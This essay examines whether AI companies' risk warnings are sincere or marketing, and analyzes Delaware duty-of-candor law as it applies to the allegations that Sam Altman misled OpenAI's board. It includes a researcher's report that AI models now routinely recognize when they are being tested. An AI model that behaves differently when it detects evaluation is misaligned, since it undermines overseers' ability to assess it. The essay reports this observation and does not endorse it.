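AI companies have a commercial interest in warning about AI's dangers. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Rules that restrict open models would help both companies. Even The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile account, grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere. It says the corporate message, that AI is extremely dangerous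 but manageable by the right people, is useful to a company selling shares.

The argument intensified in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosted. Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. He also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI and asked Amodei to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry" (The Indian Express, 2026).

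Anthropic denied that Amodei had made the prediction, and its communications chief called the claim "Complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). According to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*, when an Anthropic employee called the claim "completely false", Baker thanked the employee for setting the record straight and said that his broader concern was Amodei's messaging. Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not personally denied the remark. The public evidence for the remark is still secondhand, from people Baker did not name.

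Amodei replied to the rest in a long post on X. He said his messages had covered risks and benefits about equally, and that social media clips were taken from the gloomy parts. He thought the public disliked AI because people had distrusted companies, governments and the tech industry for decades. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei wrote that most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." Until then, he said, Anthropic would be honest about the risks.

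Amodei was counting what he had written, while Baker was judging what the public had heard. Neither offered a tally, which would be more useful if it weighted each statement by its visibility, as Bensinger proposes. Baker's complaint fits badly with the theory that fear sells AI, because if the warnings turn people against data centers, they hurt Anthropic too. Ma also notes that Amodei and Altman both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares, which suggests that neither thought such warnings would attract investors.

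Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or spending, or less capable models, as anyone can check in the texts of the bills. Sacks answered that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", with models stuck in a queue for approval while China moved ahead. He may be right about the queue, and such a system might favor Anthropic even if Amodei believes everything he says about the danger.

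### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a thread that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and asked researchers to push for different conditions. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints much of the thread.

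Coxon gave up money to say this. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have vested after six. He told her he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is correct, but he still owns equity in OpenAI, which might also gain if frightening claims made AI look powerful. He also gained attention from the thread, which got more than 115 million views. Still, few people would give up so much money for a claim they didn't believe when they could have waited two months to make it.

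He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about what a race would do. His charge was that the race itself was irresponsible, but someone who read only "Neither company is acting responsibly" might have imagined skipped tests or buried results.

Several colleagues backed Coxon, including Hubinger, who said Coxon was correct. Stanciuc, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), emphasized Hubinger's next statement, that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. This statement was a poor way to attract investors, though one could suspect Hubinger of helping to sell the company's products because he still worked there. A message that the danger is great and Anthropic can manage it would help to sell shares, but he was telling investors that it couldn't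 yet manage the danger he feared most.

Coxon's claim that executives sound more frightened in private also counts against the marketing theory, since executives who were exaggerating would sound more frightened in public. But he did not name the executives, so nobody can compare their public and private statements. The blogger Zvi adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, and that this is why many of the people who speak out have already left. A company using extinction as advertising would have little reason to do that, though it might want to control how alarming its message was.

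Sacks drew a different conclusion from the way executives behave. According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he told CBS News that it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while thinking that frontier AI would end humanity, and that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or let someone else lead. But Coxon wrote in his thread that people at Anthropic understand the stakes and believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. This reasoning is convenient for people who want to go on building AI, but they can sincerely believe it, so their continued work is only weak evidence that they don't believe the warnings.

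### What the warnings' defenders can show

In October 2026, Alexander replied to three versions of the marketing charge: that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to achieve regulatory capture. He called all three "clearly false".

The best evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere is that he discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. A 62-page record of the conversation survives. In 2017 he told an interviewer that he worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, though by then he worked at OpenAI and had a stake in the industry. The 2013 record makes it very hard to claim that he invented his concern to sell a product, but it doesn't rule out that business has affected how loudly he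 voices it or which dangers he stresses.

Alexander also lists people who gave up money or positions. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, turned to activism without having worked for a major AI company. LeCun, the third winner, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A financial motive could explain reassurance as well as warnings. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, alleges that industry insiders have been promoting attacks on people who warn about AI.

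To show that the warnings might be accurate, Alexander needs different evidence, so he cites a 2024 survey by AI Impacts of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of those surveyed thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

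The survey shows that concern extends well beyond the people selling AI. Alexander goes further, saying that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at the companies, but he cites no matching survey of company staff. The result also doesn't necessarily show growing alarm, since between 38% and 51% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

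Wording affected other answers even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But they gave even odds that machines could fully take over every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. People whose forecasts can differ by 69 years on such similar questions probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind. The researchers understand AI systems better than most people, so it matters that many of them take the danger seriously, but the survey can't establish whether the right number is 1%, 10% or 40%.

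### Sincere people can be wrong

In the 1840s thousands of Americans believed the preacher William Miller, who had calculated from the Bible that Christ was about to return. Some left their crops unharvested before the final date, October 22, 1844. Nobody could reasonably have accused them of marketing, but their belief was false. Giving something up is good evidence that people believe a claim, but it doesn't strengthen their reasons for believing it. Some advocates also come to believe their own exaggerations by repeating them.

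Coxon's resignation is therefore strong evidence about him but only weak evidence about superintelligence. It carries some weight because he had trained the models and had seen more than an outsider could. He told Mills it was now "just a daily fact" of the work that models recognize when they are in a test. Other researchers can check that observation, but his fear for the end of the decade is a forecast based on it.

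The public also hears from an unusual selection of researchers. Suppose that 2,000 people work on AI at a company, that their average estimate of the chance of extinction is 10%, and that two of them put it above 80%. Those two are the most likely to resign and explain why on television, so viewers may think insiders typically put the risk that high. Pressure on current staff to keep quiet has the opposite effect, because the public doesn't hear from worried people who stay. People who already feared AI were also more likely to join Anthropic, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who arrived with no opinion.

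Proof of a selfish motive would not make warnings about AI false. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglars and may well overstate how many there are, so a careful customer would check the crime figures rather than dismiss the risk.

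## What executives owe a board, and the allegations at OpenAI

The directors of an AI company often have nobody to ask about the company except the executives they supervise. Directors usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year, while the executives run the company every day and decide what the directors read before a meeting. If executives tell the board that a new model has passed its safety review, a director who doubts it has to ask people who work for the chief executive.

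In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the OpenAI business that sold ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors were supposed to put its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity ahead of investors' profits. They could stop an unsafe launch or dismiss the chief executive, but only if they knew there was a reason to. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought this structure could resist pressure from investors. But it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

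On November 17, 2023, the board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". He was back as chief executive within days. The people involved still disagree about whether the accusation was true.

### What officers must tell directors

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's judges have written most of the leading American rulings on the duty of candor. One is Laster (2023), *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders had accused the former head of human resources at McDonald's of harassing employees and ignoring signs of harassment across the company. Laster let the claim go ahead without deciding whether the accusations were true, because at that stage he had to assume they were.

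Laster did decide that officers must gather information for the board and report signs of serious wrongdoing. A board meets perhaps six to ten times a year, he noted, and can't supervise a company unless its full-time managers tell it what they see. Officers are also the board's agents, and an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows, or should know, his principal would want. This duty has two limits. The board can tell an officer what it does and doesn't want to hear, and an officer need not reveal something if that would violate a superior duty to someone else. In the opinion, which the Delaware Courts publish in full, Laster thought that an officer who told his directors he had no obligation to report to them would soon lose his job.

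An officer has to tell the board only what is material. Valihura (2020), writing for a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, described material information as "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" when they make a decision. John Haley ran Towers Watson, a consulting firm that agreed in 2015 to merge with Willis. His board knew that he would lead the combined company and would probably earn more. In September, an investor in Willis showed him a pay plan that could bring him more than $140 million over three years, compared with a maximum of about $24 million in his last three years at Towers. Haley then renegotiated the merger on behalf of his own shareholders. The shareholders later sued, alleging that he had never told the board about the plan.

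A lower court dismissed the claim, partly because the plan was only a proposal and the board already knew that Haley had a conflict of interest. Valihura disagreed because the plan could have made the conflict much worse, and the director in charge of executive pay had testified that he would have wanted to know about it. She did not think it was enough that Haley had kept the board generally informed about the merger. Another Towers executive knew about the plan, but that made no difference because he was not a director. One judge dissented. He accepted the same legal principles but thought the board already knew enough. Like Laster, the majority decided only whether the case could continue, and it did not find that Haley had put his own interests first.

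Courts can undo decisions that a board made because insiders deceived it. Valihura relied on a 1989 ruling about the sale of the publisher Macmillan, whose chief executive favored a bid by the investment firm KKR and stood to benefit if it won. He secretly told KKR what its rival had offered. The next day, he and another executive said nothing about this while the board, which thought the auction was fair, accepted KKR's offer. The judges called their silence a fraud on the board. Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but they stop doing so when insiders have misled the directors for their own gain. The judges also blamed the directors for leaving the chief executive in charge of an auction in which he had a personal interest.

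It is harder to make an officer pay damages for keeping quiet. Laster cited a 2010 ruling that an officer is liable for failing to pass on information only if he was disloyal or grossly negligent. In Delaware, gross negligence means something close to recklessness. He also discussed a case involving Tower Air, an airline whose officers had allegedly ignored their safety director's reports of poor maintenance. A federal appeals court let that claim proceed because "Lives are on the line," but it was "less sure" that failing to tell the directors was enough for a claim.

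But a board can dismiss an officer it no longer trusts without a court's permission or proof that he lied. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without such proof.

### A board without shareholders

A nonprofit has no owners, so the information its officers give the board matters for different reasons. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that one of their main jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was fairly standard.

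A fact can therefore be material to a nonprofit board even if it has no effect on profits. An ordinary company's directors might not care that a model skipped an internal review if it worked and broke no law. But OpenAI's directors were supposed to make sure its AI was safe, so they would have had good reason to ask why it skipped the review.

The duty is also harder for outsiders to enforce at a charity. Shareholders brought the McDonald's and Towers Watson cases, but a charity has no shareholders, and enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. The directors may be the only people able to notice that an officer has misled them.

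### ChatGPT and the startup fund

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on the board that dismissed Altman, made several accusations on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. One was that nobody told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, said at the 2026 trial that the directors were extremely worried that the launch involved no "semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account is consistent with Toner's.

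Altman said a few days after the podcast that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", based on a generation of models that outside developers could already use. A chief executive who expected a modest experiment might honestly have thought the board didn't need to hear about it. Toner was accusing him of staying silent, which isn't lying. The legal question would be whether he should have known the directors would want to be told. Some directors worked at OpenAI and presumably knew, but their knowledge did not inform the rest of the board.

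Toner also said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he kept presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. When his ownership became public in early 2024, OpenAI said it had temporarily put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to set it up, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. He gave up control that spring.

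If OpenAI's account is right, this is a much weaker case than Haley's, because Altman didn't stand to make money. The directors might still have wanted to know that their chief executive legally controlled a fund with the company's name, especially if they were relying on his description of himself as independent. Valihura wrote that a board may let someone with a conflict of interest negotiate for the company if it knows about the conflict and manages it. Altman could likewise have told the board about the fund in one sentence, and it could have approved the arrangement.

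### Safety reviews

Toner's most serious accusation on the podcast was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, gives an example in her 2025 biography of Altman. She writes that he told the directors in late 2022 that three features of the language model GPT-4 had been through the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

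Mira Murati described a similar incident from her time as OpenAI's chief technology officer. In recorded testimony that the jury heard in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the deployment safety board. She checked with the company's top lawyer, whose account differed, and she testified that Altman had not told her the truth. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked him to assume those facts, so his answer is not evidence that they were true.

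Murati was an officer, not a director, so a false statement to her would not by itself have misled the board. But it could have kept the board ignorant, because a chief technology officer who believes the lawyers have waived a review has no reason to warn the directors. McCauley said the board was also hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's alleged dishonesty.

Altman may have misunderstood or misremembered what a lawyer had told him, in which case he said something false without lying. Murati could not testify to what he believed. Repeated incidents make misunderstanding less plausible, and Toner testified that the directors had relied on a pattern. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she said, according to Fortune (2026). She said the pattern concerned his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

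Altman answered in general terms when he testified at the trial on May 12, denying that he had tried to deceive the board. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk's lawyers used the accounts of Murati, Toner and others to challenge him.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. It praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and said that the release of ChatGPT had made other companies rush. Altman complained to Toner that the paper had harmed OpenAI.

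She and others allege that he then misled other directors in order to remove her. According to Hagey, he told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, that McCauley thought Toner obviously had to leave the board. When Sutskever told McCauley this, she denied having said it. Unlike the accusation about ChatGPT, this one concerns a false statement made to a director about the board's own business. If it is true, the deception was easy to discover, because the directors only had to talk to each other.

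*The New Yorker* reported in December 2023 that, according to a person familiar with Altman's thinking, he admitted he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board. In March 2024 he said publicly that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and apologized for not handling it with more grace. Altman was free to argue for Toner's removal, but the allegation is that he lied to the other directors about her, which he has never accepted.

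### Sutskever's memo

In 2023, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the directors who did not work at OpenAI. He confirmed at the trial that it accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, which he thought was damaging trust and productivity. Reuters reported that he had prepared it at the board's request and had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

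In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati. He had believed what she told him, but said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. So for incidents he knew about only through her, the memo and her testimony should count as roughly one source. McCauley and Toner add accounts of their own dealings with Altman as directors, though they also have an interest in defending their decision to fire him.

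Murati and Sutskever both accused Altman of deception and then helped to bring him back. Murati testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but also that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller explanation. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed. Both could think Altman was dishonest and still think that losing him would be worse. Both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them some interest in damaging its reputation, but Murati raised her concerns before she had her own company.

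### The WilmerHale review

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary on March 8, 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances or statements to investors. The new board said it had full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board.

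The summary's finding that Altman's conduct didn't require dismissal doesn't clear him, because such conduct may still be dishonest. Toner and McCauley said afterward they had told the investigators that deception and manipulation should be unacceptable. But lawyers who had seen thousands of documents did not conclude that the board had to remove him. The summary doesn't go through the accusations one by one, so readers can't tell whether the investigators thought, for example, that Altman had misdescribed a safety approval.

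The finding about product safety concerns why the directors dismissed Altman. They could have lost trust in his reports about safety without thinking that any product was dangerous. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, cited the finding in his response to Toner's podcast interview and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He did not say there whether the board had received accurate information.

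### What the verdict decided

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI persuaded him to give $38 million to a charity and then turned it into a business. He sought about $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit and the removal of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). OpenAI answered that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit company and had wanted to control it himself. Musk owned a competitor, xAI.

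On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment failed without the jurors reaching the merits, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026).

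So the verdict did not resolve whether Altman was candid with his board. Even a decision on the merits might not have settled that, because Musk's case was about what OpenAI owed its charitable purpose and its donors. The directors' accusations mattered mainly to Altman's credibility as a witness. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS.

Witnesses in the trial made several of the accusations under oath, which is better evidence than a podcast or an anonymous quotation. Nobody with the power to rule on the accusations has said which witnesses to believe.

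### Keeping facts from a board for the sake of safety

Nobody has shown that Altman withheld facts to protect the public from a bad decision by the board, and he doesn't claim that he did. But an executive who fears AI could be tempted to do so. Suppose the head of research at an AI company learns that her team could train a far more capable model within three months. She doesn't think anyone could control it. The company is short of money, and she expects the directors to order the training as soon as they hear about it. May she leave the discovery out of her report to them?

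She has a serious argument for doing so. She understands the danger better than people who meet a few times a year, and she can't take information back once the directors have it. Directors talk to investors, and a rival may hear about the discovery too. If the company belongs to a nonprofit, she can add that the board has authority only to serve the mission. If the directors are about to betray that mission, keeping them ignorant might serve it better than informing them. Unlike the executives at Macmillan, she isn't hiding a pay plan and gains nothing from the silence.

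She would stretch the exception Laster described if she claimed a superior duty to everyone the model could kill. That exception usually covers an obligation such as keeping another client's confidence. An exception for an officer's private judgment about the public good would be much wider, because every officer has such a judgment.

An executive who fears that a reckless competitor will build the model first could use the same argument to hide a failed safety test, so that a board he considers too timid won't delay the launch. He may be as sincere as the executive who withholds facts because she thinks the board is too bold, and if her reason justifies concealment, so does his. The directors can't tell which kind of executive they have, and neither will volunteer the information they need to find out.

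The risk that a board is missing something important also grows with the number of officers who might withhold it. Suppose a board relies on five officers, each of whom has a 10% chance of keeping back something important because the directors might misuse it. If the officers decide independently, the board has the full picture only about 59% of the time. The officers wouldn't know what the others had left out either, so one might recommend a budget assuming that no major advance was near, while the head of research, in the same meeting, knew that one was.

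If the directors discover what she has done, they will have reason to doubt her later warnings too. McCauley testified that OpenAI's directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board that doubts its head of research can check everything itself, which part-time directors can seldom manage, or replace her with someone who may not care about safety at all.

She has other ways to act on her fear. She can report the discovery with a written recommendation against using it. If she is worried about leaks, she can ask the board to let only one director and an outside expert see the details, since a board is allowed to decide what it hears. She can agree with the directors in advance on the safeguards that must exist before anyone trains such a model. If they vote to go ahead anyway, she can resign, or take the matter to the state attorney general if a nonprofit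 controls the company.

Even after these steps, the directors might overrule her, train the model and lose control of it. Her honesty would then have contributed to a disaster that silence could have prevented, and anyone who defends candor has to accept that possibility. The case for silence is strongest when the directors are abusing their power, for example by planning to sell a dangerous model to criminals, and there is no time to reach an authority that could stop them. She could defend her silence openly afterward, as Yudkowsky would require of a justified lie. The case is weaker in an ordinary disagreement about how much risk to take, because the board exists to settle such disagreements.

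In that case she can still refuse to take part. If she tells the directors she is withholding a result until they agree on safeguards, she is defying them, and they may well dismiss her. But they will know something is missing and can ask someone else what it is.

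## The secrecy of the directors who removed Sam Altman

The directors who accused Altman of a lack of candor had hidden their own plans from him for weeks, until their decision was final. In the fall of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, and three people who did not work there, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman and Brockman, then said very little about why. They had better reasons for hiding the plan than for not explaining the decision.

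### From the memo to the vote

Sutskever told the jury in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, RTÉ reported. His earlier account, in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, differs slightly. He said he had not been planning to remove Altman, because it wasn't feasible while most of the board was friendly with him. Then several directors left in quick succession.

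In October 2023, two executives began telling the directors that they could not trust Altman, Toner said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he sent them his 52-page memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He also sent them a similar memo about Brockman. He kept the first memo from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

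The four directors discussed removing Altman for several weeks. Toner said they told almost nobody except their lawyers, so almost none of the staff knew, and neither did Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The directors removed Altman on November 17, and Brockman described the day in a post on X that evening. He wrote that Sutskever had texted Altman the night before, asking to talk at noon. Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him they were firing him. Minutes later Sutskever told Brockman that he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. Brockman quit the same day.

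### Five days

OpenAI's announcement said that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati interim chief executive. Over the weekend, executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and late on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

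On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors resigned and brought him back. The signers complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests. Sutskever signed too, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

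Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

### Why the directors hid the plan

Toner's main reason for secrecy was that Altman would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board if he suspected anything, and might prevent the directors from voting at all. Her reasoning is supported by the narrow majority, since removing him took at least four of the six directors' votes and he needed to win over only one of those four. If a week's warning had given him an independent 20% chance of changing each director's mind, all four would have held firm only about 41% of the time. Sutskever did change his mind within three days of the vote, after seeing the reaction, and he might have done so sooner if the reaction had come first. Toner also alleges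 that by late October Altman was already lying to other directors to push her off the board.

Secrecy kept Altman from pressuring the directors, but it also denied him any chance to change their minds with a good answer. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences his memo described. He had not asked OpenAI's top lawyer about the safety review that Murati accused Altman of misdescribing. He had included a damaging claim about Brockman's earlier career without asking Brockman about it, and explained, "It didn't occur to me." He realized later that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board. The memo suggested colleagues the directors might talk to, but he remembered no discussion about doing so. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

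Sutskever has reasons to play down the case he once made against Altman. He still owns a stake in OpenAI that has grown, and he thinks OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees. But his admissions about what he failed to check are easier to believe because they reflect badly on him.

Interviewing more people would have raised the risk of a leak. Checking documents would have raised it much less, and Toner had reportedly done that a year earlier, when she asked for the safety approvals of GPT-4's features. The directors could also have kept the plan secret until noon on Friday and then spent an hour questioning Altman before they voted. OpenAI's 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review criticized them for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to address their concerns.

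Toner would answer that the directors had already heard Altman out. She said he always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, and that after years of this the four directors no longer believed him. That is a sensible reason to dismiss a chief executive, but it doesn't cover incidents the directors knew about only from executives, because his explanation of those would have been new to them.

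### What a director may keep from a fellow director

Altman and Brockman were directors as well as executives, and Delaware law gives directors strong rights to information. The judge in the McDonald's case had set out those rights ten years earlier in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (Laster, 2013). According to the opinion, Jason Kalisman's fellow directors at Morgans Hotel Group secretly negotiated a deal that would have given another director's investment firm a large stake in the company. When Kalisman asked, the company told him that nothing was in the works. He learned of the deal the day before the vote, in an email with eleven attachments.

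The other directors later claimed that attorney-client privilege let them keep the company's legal advice from him. Laster disagreed. A director's right to information is "essentially unfettered", he wrote, and a company cannot choose which directors receive what. He recognized three limits on the right to see legal advice:

- The directors can agree beforehand to restrict it.
- The board can openly appoint a committee without the director, and the committee can keep its own lawyers' advice confidential.
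- The board can withhold advice once the director and the company are so clearly opposed that he can't reasonably think the board's lawyers also represent him.

Fear that a director will misuse information isn't enough to justify withholding it, though concrete evidence might be. Kalisman's opponents also could not use their own secrecy to make the third limit apply earlier. Laster dated the conflict from the day they openly excluded Kalisman, because they had been misleading him until then.

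By this reasoning, OpenAI's four directors could have voted openly to investigate Altman and kept the investigators' legal advice from him. But he would then have known about the inquiry, which they wanted to avoid. Kalisman's case, however, was about access to documents in a lawsuit and did not decide whether a secret vote is valid.

A closer parallel is *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Jacobs, 2014), a Delaware Supreme Court ruling about a software company. The company's four other directors agreed to dismiss its founder and chief executive, Eldon Klaassen. Two of them had warned him weeks before that his job was in danger, but the directors didn't tell him when they would act, because they worried about what he might do with access to the company's bank accounts, software and staff. One director also emailed him a false reason for inviting the company's lawyer to the meeting.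 Klaassen sued seven months later and lost. The court held that directors need no advance notice of what will come up at a regular board meeting. It also said that the deception made his removal voidable at most, meaning it stood unless he challenged it successfully, and that he had accepted it by helping with the transition.

Special meetings may be different. *Terminating the CEO*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says the ruling strongly implies that directors must know the specific agenda of a special meeting in advance, although the court did not have to decide that. A video call arranged by text message the night before sounds more like a special meeting than a regular one. If it was, Brockman had a stronger complaint than Altman, since by his account he heard about the call only after it had happened. Neither man took the question to court.

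Delaware's judges have since become less comfortable with boardroom ambushes. In *OptimisCorp v. Waite* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court's justices disliked the idea that "cliques of the board may confer and sandbag a fellow director". They also refused to endorse the view that a faction may deceive other directors about the purpose of a special meeting if it believes the result will be good for the company. Five years later the same court upheld a ruling that undid a chief executive's takeover of his board because he had deceived a fellow director, even though he had broken no technical rule (*Delaware high court agrees proof of director deception is enough to invalidate*, 2021). The judges treated telling a director something false as much worse than not warning him, and Sutskever's text, as Brockman described it, only asked Altman to talk.

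### Why they explained so little afterward

After the vote, Altman could no longer block it, so the directors needed other reasons to stay quiet. One was legal advice. According to Fortune (2024), the podcast's host said Toner "was advised to keep mum" during an internal investigation, apparently on lawyers' advice, and the episode was described as her first long interview since the investigation closed. But the investigation began only as part of the deal for Altman's return. It can explain her silence that winter, but not the board's silence between Friday and Tuesday, when the employees were making up their minds.

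The directors may also have had unpublished legal advice about those five days. A lawyer might well warn that a detailed accusation of dishonesty invites a defamation suit. But the announcement already accused Altman of dishonesty. The directors could have said only that they had lost confidence in him, which would have accused him of nothing in particular, or they could have given examples that he could answer. Instead, readers learned that he had supposedly misled the board, but not whether it was about something serious or trivial.

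Their other reason was to protect the people who had come to them. Toner said colleagues were afraid Altman would retaliate, and that he had done so before. According to Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, the directors felt they could not reveal that Murati had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. This is a strong reason not to publish the screenshots, but it doesn't explain why they published nothing. Some of Toner's examples on the podcast came from the directors' own experience. They knew without any informant that nobody had told them about the launch of ChatGPT, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Murati was pressing them for a fuller explanation that weekend, so they could have asked her what she would let them disclose.

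### The explanations other people supplied

Employees heard from Altman's side instead. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors got reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say "There's been an evil coup". Toner said that people inside the company heard early on that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or OpenAI would be destroyed. The eventual deal was neither of these, but employees had no other account to compare with what they had heard.

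Some people suspected a plan to help a rival. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other, but Reuters reported that week, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner probably the most.

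At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer also brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. The lawyer asked about Toner's paper praising Anthropic, which Sutskever thought came close to being "obviously inappropriate" for a director.

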